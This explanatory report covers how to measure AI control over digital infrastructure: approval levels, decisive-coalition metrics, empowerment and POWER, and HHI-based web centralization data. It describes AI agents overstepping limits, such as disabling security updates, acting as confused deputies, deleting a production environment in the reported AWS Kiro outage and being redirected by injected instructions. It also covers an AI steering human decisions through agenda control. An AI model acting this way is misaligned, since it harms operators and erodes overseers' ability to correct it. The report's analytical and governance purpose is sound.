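# Measuring how far AI systems control digital infrastructure, and how this differs from loss of human control

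## Digital infrastructure and how AI systems act within it

Digital infrastructure consists of the networks, computing and cloud facilities, stored data and shared online services that other activities depend on. Hospitals, shops, banks and tax offices run on it. Human administrators have long maintained it with help from programs that follow fixed rules, and AI systems now do part of the work. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that AI systems that can act on their own increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

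Once AI systems can change a network setting or delete a database, it makes sense to ask how much of the infrastructure they control and how many separate parties hold that control. Whether people have lost the ability to direct or stop the systems is a different question, though the two are easily confused.

### What the infrastructure consists of

Booking a doctor's appointment on a phone can use all four layers of digital infrastructure: networks, computing and cloud, data, and shared services. A mobile network carries the patient's request to the clinic's booking site, which runs on a server, a computer that the clinic rents in a data centre. A database holds the doctor's diary and the patient's record. Before the site gives access to either, a national digital identity service confirms that the patient is the right person.

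*AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (World Economic Forum, 2026) covers most of this list by classifying infrastructure according to the state of its data. Connectivity (fibre, undersea cables, 5G, satellites) carries data in motion, computing processes data in use, and storage holds data at rest. The report classifies the infrastructure that AI itself runs on, but the same division works just as well for the clinic.

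Shared services form the top layer. They count as digital infrastructure because so much else depends on them, even though they look like ordinary applications. The Forum cites a survey of 33 countries in the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, in which 85% had adopted data-sharing systems and 73% had digital identity in their public infrastructure. When a shared login service fails, every office that relies on it stops too, even if the office's own servers are working.

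An AI system with access to one layer may in practice be able to act on several. For example, someone with the administrator's password to the clinic's cloud account can often reach the server, the database and the network settings from the same screen.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a mathematical object. For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). When given text, a large language model only returns more text.

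An AI system is a model plus the parts that connect it to the world, including at least an interface for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools, accounts and permissions, rather than only producing text for a person to use. Developers write code, known as scaffolding, to connect the model to components such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface.

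Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's, and that the distinction between model and system became less clear as those definitions developed. They object in particular to a 2022 OECD framework in which a model can "interact with" its environment. In their example, a game-playing model only produces a probability for each possible action and the surrounding software carries the action out, so the capacity to act belongs to the system.

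The same model can power both a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that holds the master password to a hospital network. Its test scores are identical in both cases, so measuring what AI controls requires looking at deployments and permissions, and ranking models by ability will not help much.

"Agent" has no consensus definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, which summarises the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods. Sometimes the agents pass work from one to the next, and sometimes one supervises the rest. Some can also create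 sub-agents for part of a job, as the Australian-led guidance notes. This complicates counting, because a supervisor with twelve helpers, all working through one account, might count as thirteen agents or as one.

### How an agent comes to change something

Say the clinic's IT manager wants an agent to keep the booking server running and to install its security updates.

The manager starts by giving the agent an account. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes what this involves. The agent needs its own identity, so that the clinic's access controls can tell it apart from a human. It needs a way to prove that identity (authentication), typically a secret key or a digital token, and rules on what that identity may do (authorization). Booth and colleagues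 also want to link each agent to a specific human user, so that somebody answers for its actions.

Next the manager connects tools. A tool is software that the agent can call, such as a command that reads the server's logs or one that restarts it. Tools and permissions together determine what IMDA calls the action-space, the range of things the agent can do. Some agents work only in a sandbox, a closed area from which they cannot affect anything else, while others reach the organisation's internal systems or outside services. The difference between read and write access matters a lot, because an agent that can read the diary database could leak it, while one that can write to it could also cancel every appointment on Monday. The action-space is harder to define for agents that operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, since they can do roughly whatever the computer allows.

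The agent also needs a goal and a trigger, which is a condition that starts it. The Australian-led guidance gives "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal, and a trigger might be a failed health check. The scaffolding then sends the model the goal and the latest readings, the model outputs a proposed action, and the scaffolding runs the matching tool and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. The agent "decides" only in the sense that the model's output, rather than a person's choice, determines which action comes next.

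Whether the action goes ahead at once depends on the approval rules. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- The manager reviews and approves every action.
- Agent and manager work together. The agent waits for approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the manager can pause it or take over at any time.
- The agent asks only at critical steps or failures, for instance before deleting a database.
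- The agent asks for nothing, and the manager watches or audits the work afterwards.

This, along with how detailed the agent's instructions are, makes up what IMDA calls autonomy. IMDA treats autonomy separately from action-space, which is useful because an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. The clinic could let an agent restart a single server whenever the model's output calls for it, which would give the agent a lot of autonomy within a small action-space. It could also give an agent access to everything but approve each step by hand.

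After approval, or without it, the tool runs and the change takes effect. A log should record what happened and under which identity.

An approval step can give people less control than it seems to. People who sign off a long stream of sensible-looking requests tend to stop reading them, a habit called automation bias. IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. An override rate near zero is hard to interpret, because the agent may nearly always be right or the reviewer may not be looking. Response times help somewhat, since nobody can check a complicated database change in two seconds. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so looser oversight will presumably become more common as the number of agents grows.

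Permissions matter at least as much. In one scenario from the Australian-led guidance, a company gives an update agent write access across the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies invented this scenario, but it illustrates a common security problem known as the "confused deputy", in which the agent's account can do things that the requester's account cannot. In another of their examples, which closely resembles the clinic's, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots.

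The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job needs. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to do this for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its job will require, and they leave the question open. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" for super intelligence, where the earlier paper had "AI"), now includes a summary of the comments received by NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, which is still inviting more.

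The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is hard to reconcile with their observation that agents already support mission-critical work.

### Who is involved

At least four parties are involved with the clinic's agent. The developer trains the model or builds the system around it. The cloud host runs the computers. The deploying organisation, here the clinic, deploys the agent and grants it an account. The user gives the agent tasks or relies on the result. Users can include the receptionist who asks it why the site is slow and the patient, who may not know it exists.

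Real supply chains are longer and more complicated. One company often builds its product on another company's model, so IMDA distinguishes firms that provide a platform from those that build a system or app on it. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* explains that cloud providers typically supply computing power to both model developers and model users, and depend in turn on makers of chips and networking equipment. A single firm can fill several of these roles.

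Legal responsibility has begun to depend on these divisions. The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers different obligations. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

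Each party can also do something the others cannot. The developer can alter or withdraw the model, the host can switch off the machines, the clinic can cancel the agent's account, and the patient can phone instead. If the developer updates the model, the agent may behave differently the next day even though nobody at the clinic has changed anything. So there is no single obvious answer to who controls the booking server, even before considering how much the AI decides.

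### Three questions that are easy to confuse

News of an AI agent running some part of the internet tends to raise three questions at once: how much AI systems decide, how few controllers there are, and whether people can still correct the systems. The answer to one need not determine the answers to the others.

The share of decisions AI systems make, the concentration of control, and people's ability to correct the systems they depend on can vary separately. If a thousand clinics each run their own independently built agent, AI systems may make nearly every technical decision, but control is spread across a thousand places and any clinic can cancel its agent's account the next day. If one company's human engineers run all thousand sites by hand instead, control is highly concentrated even though AI decides nothing. If the only person who understood the server at one remote clinic has retired,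 and the agent has the only working administrator account, the people there can no longer correct the system they depend on, even though the clinic barely affects the national totals.

The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. How much AI decides is measured as a share of decisions, which is not simple to count because most business deployments, according to IMDA, mix fixed rules with some autonomy. How few controllers there are is measured by how unevenly control is spread, which economists usually summarise with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a sum of squared shares. Whether people can correct the systems depends on working off-switches, spare skills and time. The extreme case is what AI safety researchers call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Concentration may well make correction harder, but evidence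 can only show this if the two are defined separately.

No accepted measure covers every aspect of AI control over digital infrastructure, and the partial measures come from researchers in fields that have had little reason to work together. Internet measurement researchers count which companies host websites and carry traffic. Competition economists study how few firms supply a market. The OECD, for example, reports that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the latest generations of chips require. This helps identify who could hold up the supply of computing, but not whether a person or an AI system configured a particular router. Telecoms operators grade how far their networks run without staff. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, provides a way to identify a group whose agreement settles an outcome regardless of what everyone else wants. AI safety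 researchers study the oversight, correction and shutdown of AI systems.

Much of the data is missing too. The OECD's summary article calls for more empirical evidence on how different sectors adopt and use agents, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders can see little of the systems that AI companies use internally. The most direct evidence of how much AI decides would be the agents' logs, compared with records of what people approved or overrode, and the organisations that deploy the agents hold both.

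## What it means for an AI system to control infrastructure

Counting the decisions in an agent's logs first requires a rule for saying whose decisions they were. A party controls a piece of infrastructure if it can determine what that infrastructure does, whether or not the party owns it. A party determines an outcome if a different choice by that party would have led to a different outcome and nobody else could have overruled the choice in time.

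How long counts as "in time" depends on the infrastructure. If an agent shuts down the clinic's booking server and the manager switches it back on a minute later, the agent controlled the server for a minute, which probably inconvenienced a few patients. Losing a hospital's network for a minute could be dangerous. If the agent deletes a database that has no backup, nobody can overrule it.

Presence, use, advice and ownership are related to control but distinct from it. An AI system is present on the clinic's server if somebody has installed it there, even if it can only read the logs. The receptionist uses AI to draft emails, which doesn't affect how the server runs. An AI system gives advice when it suggests a setting that a person then accepts or rejects. The cloud host owns the server, but the clinic decides what runs on it. Surveys of how many organisations have adopted AI measure presence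 and use, so their figures can rise steeply even if AI systems control no more infrastructure than before.

The name on an account doesn't prove who was in control either. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian science agency CSIRO, lists humans, AI and adversaries as the possible controllers of outcomes after an attack on a system. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the clinic's agent reads. If the agent follows them and shuts down the server, the log shows the agent's account even though the attacker determined the outcome.

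### Grades of control

Control comes in degrees. Take the decision to install a security update on the booking server. An AI system could have any of five roles in it:

- **It observes.** The system reads the server's logs and reports that an update is missing.
- **It recommends.** The system suggests installing the update tonight, and the manager decides and does the work.
- **It decides subject to approval.** The system prepares the exact change, which takes effect only if the manager approves it.
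- **It decides and executes.** The system installs the update, and the manager may read about it later.
- **It sets the objective.** The system's output determines what the server should be run for, such as whether low cost matters more than constant availability.

Telecoms operators grade their networks on a similar scale. IMDA's four levels of human involvement divide the approval and execution grades more finely, but they don't cover the setting of objectives.

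Each grade applies to one type of decision, not to the whole agent. The clinic's agent might restart the server without asking, need approval to write to the database, and only make recommendations about changing the cloud host. A single grade for the agent would hide most of these differences.

It can be hard to separate executing an objective from setting it. If the uptime-maximising agent from the Australian-led guidance switches off security updates, it is pursuing a goal that a person chose, but its output has in practice put uptime above security, which no person had decided. Vague goals leave more of these choices to the agent.

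### Decisive coalitions

Several parties often share a decision about infrastructure, which makes it harder to say who determined the outcome. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to describe this. Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, wanted to track whether people keep the capacity to shape collective outcomes as AI systems take on more decisions.

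Their model uses the decisive coalition, an idea from social choice theory that *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits to the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a coalition as decisive for option x over option y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. A coalition is decisive overall if this holds for every pair of options. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left.

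Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can settle outcomes. Minimal coalition size is the number of members such a group needs. Composition is the mix of humans and AI systems in the minimal coalitions.

Suppose the clinic belongs to a chain, and a five-member committee votes by majority on changes to the chain's patient database. Any three members can carry a vote, and three members can be chosen from five in ten ways, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

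| Human members | AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With three AI members and two humans, the AI members form a minimal coalition on their own, so they can win any vote on which they agree. The humans can win only if at least one AI member supports them.

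The average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with every replacement. But humans can carry a vote without AI support until the third replacement, when they lose that ability and the AI members become able to carry a vote without human support. An organisation that tracked only the average would miss this step, which matters most.

Who controls a committee depends on its voting rule as well as its membership. If the same committee of three AI systems and two humans needed four votes to act, it would have five minimal coalitions, each including at least one human, and the two humans together could block any decision. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as critical infrastructure. Raising the voting threshold is one way to meet such a requirement.

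These counts show which members could win a vote if they agreed, but not how often they agree. Three AI members that run on the same model will probably vote together far more often than three strangers would.

In the model, AI reduces human agency in three ways. The simplest is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If automation lets the chain cut its committee from five people to three, the minimal coalition size falls from three to two, even though no AI system has gained a vote. The second, shown in the table, is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that make decisions. The third is AI agenda control, in which people keep all the votes but AI systems influence which options reach them.

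In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. An AI system can also control a decision just by choosing the order in which people consider the options. Suppose three human managers must choose between hosting companies A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An AI assistant schedules the votes so that the winner of one pair faces the remaining company. If A faces B first, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins. An assistant that knows the managers' preferences can therefore pick the host without voting, and metrics computed from the votes alone would show no change.

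The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every other decisive group then consists of that coalition plus extra members. Social choice theorists call such a rule an oligarchy (*Graph Aggregation*, 2016), or a dictatorship if the coalition has only one member.

A rule can end up with a dictator for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Arrow's theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options without regard to the others, it has a dictator. In the proof, the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is also decisive, so with a finite number of voters the coalitions shrink until one voter is decisive alone. Majority voting avoids a dictator, but it can produce cycles like the one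 among the hosting companies, which an agenda-setter can exploit.

The end state, in which only one minimal coalition remains, therefore indicates a loss of human agency only if that coalition consists of AI systems or if the people in it are only nominal members. A committee of five people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all five, as does a clinic where one human administrator decides everything.

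Boudreaux's reasons for expecting the end state to be permanent are practical and don't follow from the mathematics. The AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decision processes would be costly and complex.

The model has to be adapted for infrastructure, where changes aren't made by vote. One could list the sets of parties whose agreement is enough to make a change. If the clinic's agent needs the manager's approval, the two of them form such a set. But if the manager can also log in and make the change by hand, the manager is decisive alone, and the minimal coalition no longer includes the agent. If the agent needs no approval, each of them can make a change alone. Voting theory doesn't allow two separate decisive groups, because they might want opposite things, but on a server both can exist, and whoever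 acts last or can lock the other out determines the outcome. The list therefore also has to record who can undo which changes, and how quickly.

The data for this would come from access permissions, approval rules and records of what people changed. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system's authority covers. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making.

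### Empowerment and POWER

Two other measures estimate how much a single agent could bring about, without listing who else takes part.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed theirs from the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and what its sensors detect some steps later as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

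Empowerment = max I(A; S)

I(A; S) is the mutual information between the sequence of actions A and the later sensor reading S, or the average number of bits of information that the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions. If the agent's actions don't affect what it later senses, its empowerment is zero.

*Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. If the clinic's agent can reliably put the booking server into any of four states (running, read-only, maintenance or off), its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With eight states it would be 3 bits. Unreliable commands lower the figure. An agent with two commands for two states has 1 bit if they always work, but about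 0.53 bits if each command produces the wrong state one time in ten.

Ordinary logs are not enough to calculate empowerment. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment depends on what happens when someone intervenes and sets the action, and that a simple correlation can mislead. If the clinic's agent always adds computing capacity just before the Monday rush, the logs will link that action to heavy traffic it didn't cause. An analyst would have to test the actions or know exactly how the system responds to them. The analyst should use a copy of the system to test whether the agent can delete the patient database.

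The analyst also has to choose how many steps to look ahead. The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps, since an agent with five possible actions has 25 sequences of two steps and nearly ten million sequences of ten.

Empowerment also depends on the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a measure based only on what an animal or robot can perceive and do. A person can make a particular neuron fire, but doesn't control it in their sense without perceiving the result. This is clearly wrong for infrastructure, because the measure would leave out an agent's ability to cut off a hospital's network if the agent couldn't detect that it had done so. The analyst should measure the states that matter to the hospital, not the ones the agent can sense.

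Even then, the formula counts every distinguishable state equally, so four colours of a status light give the same 2 bits as four states of a hospital's network. The formula also assumes one agent, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend directly to several interacting ones. For example, one agent can't keep a server off if another will switch it back on.

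Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring in goals. Their measure, POWER, is the ability to achieve a wide range of them. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a score. V(s) is the highest total score an agent could expect to collect from state s onwards, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the scores that arrive later. POWER averages over many goals:

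POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Subtracting R(s) removes the score of the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average score. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to another state and stay there can choose the higher of two scores, which averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues calculate both values. The clinic's agent can choose from four states, so by the same reasoning its POWER is 4/5. Going from four states to eight adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.80 to 0.89, because the best of eight random scores is usually not much higher than the best of four.

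Calculating POWER requires a complete map of the states and how actions connect them, plus a list of goals and their weights. The choice of goals can determine the result. If the only goal is to be switched off, an agent that is already off has the maximum POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by proving results that hold for most ways of swapping the scores among the states. But calculating a single figure for a single server still requires choosing the goals.

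The definition also assumes that the agent sees everything and always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues object that anyone could buy the winning lottery ticket through some series of actions, but it seems wrong to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. They offer another version based on the best plan the agent knows. In their example, the world has five possible final states, each given a random score between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. Under this version, an agent's power can rise when the clinic switches to a better model, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

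*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) instead studies how much power a person keeps when working with an AI system. It compares empowerment with a measure based on the probability that the person would attain each of several goals if they pursued it. If the clinic's manager has four buttons, one for each state of the server, and every button works, the manager has 2 bits of empowerment and can attain all four goals. If someone rewires the buttons so that each one produces the wrong state, empowerment is still 2 bits because each button still has a distinct result, but a manager who trusts the labels will attain none of the goals.

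The two measures can disagree in less contrived cases too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the scores they compared were correlated in random simulated environments, but agreed on the best state only about half the time. The paper also proposes monitoring the power that users retain in a deployed system with two statistics from interaction logs: how often people who pursue a goal achieve it, and how often they would have achieved it by chance. These statistics are much closer to data that an organisation might already have, although someone would still need to record what each user wanted.

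### Hard cases

If a manager approves everything the agent proposes, and would approve a harmful change just as readily, the agent's output determines what happens. By both the coalition and empowerment measures, the manager still has control. Every minimal coalition includes a human, because the manager could say no. The manager's empowerment is 1 bit, for the choice between yes and no, even if the manager never says no, because empowerment measures potential influence.

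Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity operator who faces time pressure, alert fatigue and incomplete information. An AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and the operator may accept it because it looks consistent with procedure. The operator still has the authority to refuse, but little basis for doing so. Decisions like this should probably count as AI decisions when the human reviewer had no realistic chance of catching a bad recommendation. Low override rates alone can't show that reviewers had no such chance, so researchers have to test the reviewers directly.

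Conventional routing software raises the opposite problem. Routers choose paths for internet traffic using protocols such as BGP, which networks use to share which destinations they can reach. Routers both decide and execute, continuously and without human approval, but most use no AI. If every automated decision counted as an AI decision, AI would appear to have controlled much of the internet for decades.

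Engineers wrote the routing protocol and each network's staff chose its settings, so it seems reasonable to credit its decisions to people. The argument for treating AI differently is that nobody wrote down the rule a trained model follows, but this is a difference of degree, since fixed rules can also interact in ways no engineer foresaw. The safest approach is to count people, conventional software and AI separately. Otherwise, a company that replaces a routing protocol with an AI controller will appear to have taken thousands of decisions away from people, although no person was making them one by one. Empowerment and POWER don't distinguish between the three, since both measures apply to any device that acts, including a thermostat.

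An AI system that only ranks options is harder to classify. Suppose 40 server configurations would work, and the AI shows the manager its top three. If the manager can easily look at the other 37 and sometimes does, the AI is giving advice, but if the manager never sees them, the AI has partly decided which configuration is used.

We can roughly estimate the AI's share of the selection in bits. Picking one option from 40 takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. The AI's cut from 40 options to three accounts for about 3.7 of those bits and the manager's choice for the other 1.6, so the AI did about 70% of the selecting. This treats all 40 configurations as equally plausible, which exaggerates the AI's role if most of them were obviously bad. Still, the estimate shows why a record of "human decision, AI advice" can be misleading. To do the calculation properly, an organisation would have to keep the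 full list of options as well as the shortlist.

Accounts conflict over the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that a system used by customers went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been two such outages, in which engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable", as The Stack also reported.

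In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It also called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon said an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

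Both accounts of the Cost Explorer outage could be true. Amazon's account explains why the deletion was possible, and the newspaper's sources explain how it happened. Amazon didn't say in its rebuttal who or what chose to delete the environment, which is the fact needed to judge who was in control. If the sources are right, Kiro chose to make that change and carried it out, after people had given it its task and, perhaps by mistake, the permissions it used. The AI would then have controlled one action, with effects that lasted about 13 hours, but this falls well short of controlling Cost Explorer, let alone AWS. The engineers and Amazon could still be responsible for the deletion.

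The evidence is weak on both sides, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. The agent's log and any approval records would probably resolve the question, but Amazon holds them. Attribution was also uncertain in a separate dispute in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's retail site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

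After the December outage, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production, meaning the live systems that customers use. In the coalition model, a change now needs two parties instead of one. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer. If a second AI agent can do the review, both parties could be AI systems.

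## How concentration is calculated, and what should be counted

Suppose researchers have worked out who controls every clinic booking server in a country and what share of the servers each controller has. Concentration describes how uneven those shares are. Calculating it takes a few minutes, but deciding what counts as one controller is harder. Control of the same servers can look widely spread or close to a monopoly, depending on whether the researchers count companies, AI models or cloud hosts as the controllers.

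### Top shares and the HHI

The simplest measure adds up the shares of the largest holders. If s₁ is the largest share, s₂ the next largest and so on, the share of the top k holders is:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The combined share of the top five providers is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how that share is divided among them. Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, point out that five providers host 59% of the popular websites in both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong. The two largest host 42% and 5% in Azerbaijan, and 33% and 12% in Hong Kong, so Azerbaijan depends more on one company.

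The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) uses every holder's share, and squares each percentage before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market. Squaring each share and adding the results gives an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with very many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large holders disproportionate weight. One holder with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while forty holders with 1 percent each add 40 in total.

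Internet researchers often write shares as fractions, so their HHI runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the HHI is the probability that two decisions picked at random have the same controller. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score, which is about 3.8 for the four firms above.

If two holders with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains. A merger of firms with shares of 20% and 5% therefore adds 200 points. Counting two companies as one in a study has the same effect, so grouping holders together can only raise the HHI.

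US competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated if its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above 1,800. They raised the upper threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and later returned it to 1,800. These bands are meant for judging mergers between competing firms, and there is no particular reason to treat 1,800 as a danger point for control of infrastructure. The bands also vary between studies. *Domijn* (2026), a study of the companies that register web addresses, cites a median HHI of 1,324 in 2024 for the registrars working with members of CENTR, the association of European national domain registries. It describes markets under 1,500 as competitive, but US authorities would call a market at 1,324 moderately concentrated.

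Researchers rarely know every company's market share. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, squares only the shares of named participants but keeps the rest in the market total, which gives a lower bound on the HHI. If two hosts have 40% and 30% of a market and nobody knows who has the remaining 30%, the HHI is at least 2,500. It is at most 3,400, which is the value if one other company has the entire remainder.

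The Gini coefficient, another common measure, is 0 when all holders have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many holders has nearly everything. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of openly available AI models, notes that the HHI emphasises the market leaders while the Gini coefficient measures equality across all participants. If two companies each hold half of a country's servers, the Gini coefficient is 0 but the HHI is 5,000. The HHI is therefore better for measuring how few parties are in control.

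### The web centralization score

Habib and colleagues at Stanford University wanted a measure that followed from a definition of centralization. They measured how far the real web is from a hypothetical one in which every website has its own provider.

They measure distance with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If one distribution is pictured as piles of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape them into another distribution, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. Here each website is one unit of earth, and each provider is a pile whose height is the number of websites it hosts. In the fully decentralized web, C websites form C piles of height 1.

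Habib and colleagues define the distance from a pile of height a to a pile of height 1 as (a − 1)/C. All the provider's a websites have to move, so flattening its pile takes a(a − 1)/C units of work. Adding up the work for all the providers and dividing by C, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, gives the centralization score:

S = Σ (aᵢ/C)² − 1/C

For example, suppose three providers host six, three and one of ten websites. The work is 6 × 5/10 = 3 for the largest provider, 3 × 2/10 = 0.6 for the next, and zero for the last, which already has only one site. The total is 3.6, and dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.36. The formula gives the same score, since 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.36.

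Since aᵢ/C is a provider's share, the score is the HHI, on the scale from 0 to 1, minus 1/C. Habib and colleagues used 10,000 websites for every country, so the difference is always 0.0001, or one point on the 10,000-point scale, and the score ranks countries exactly as the HHI would. The search for the least work is also unnecessary here, because the work of moving a website depends only on the pile it leaves. The more elaborate framework does let other researchers change its parts. Habib and colleagues suggest giving busier websites more weight, or counting only the websites that need a provider to function.

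### Hosting, DNS and certificates in 150 countries

The study covers three layers of the web. Hosting providers deliver the website to the visitor. DNS providers run the directory that turns a web address into a server's numerical address. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that let a browser check it has reached the real site.

Habib and colleagues took the 10,000 websites that Chrome users visit most in each of 150 countries, which came to 588,000 different domains. Working from Stanford in May 2023, they looked up every domain and recorded which organisation's network served the site, which one ran its DNS and which authority had issued its certificate. To check that the location didn't distort the results, they repeated the hosting lookups in December 2024 through measurement devices around the world. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96.

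| Layer | Average score | Most centralized | Least centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 0.143 | Thailand, 0.355 | Iran, 0.041 |
| DNS | 0.138 | Indonesia, 0.376 | Czechia, 0.039 |
| Certificate authorities | 0.201 | Slovakia, 0.330 | Taiwan, 0.131 |

Thailand's hosting score is equivalent to about three providers with equal shares. The equivalent number is about seven for the United States, which is the median country, and about 24 for Iran.

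Two American companies, Cloudflare and Amazon, account for most of the variation between countries in hosting concentration. Their combined share had a correlation of 0.90 with a country's concentration score. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, serves 60% of the popular sites in Thailand and is the largest provider in every country except Japan, where Amazon leads. The number of providers made little difference, since Thailand and Iran are at opposite extremes of the score but have 328 and 444 providers respectively.

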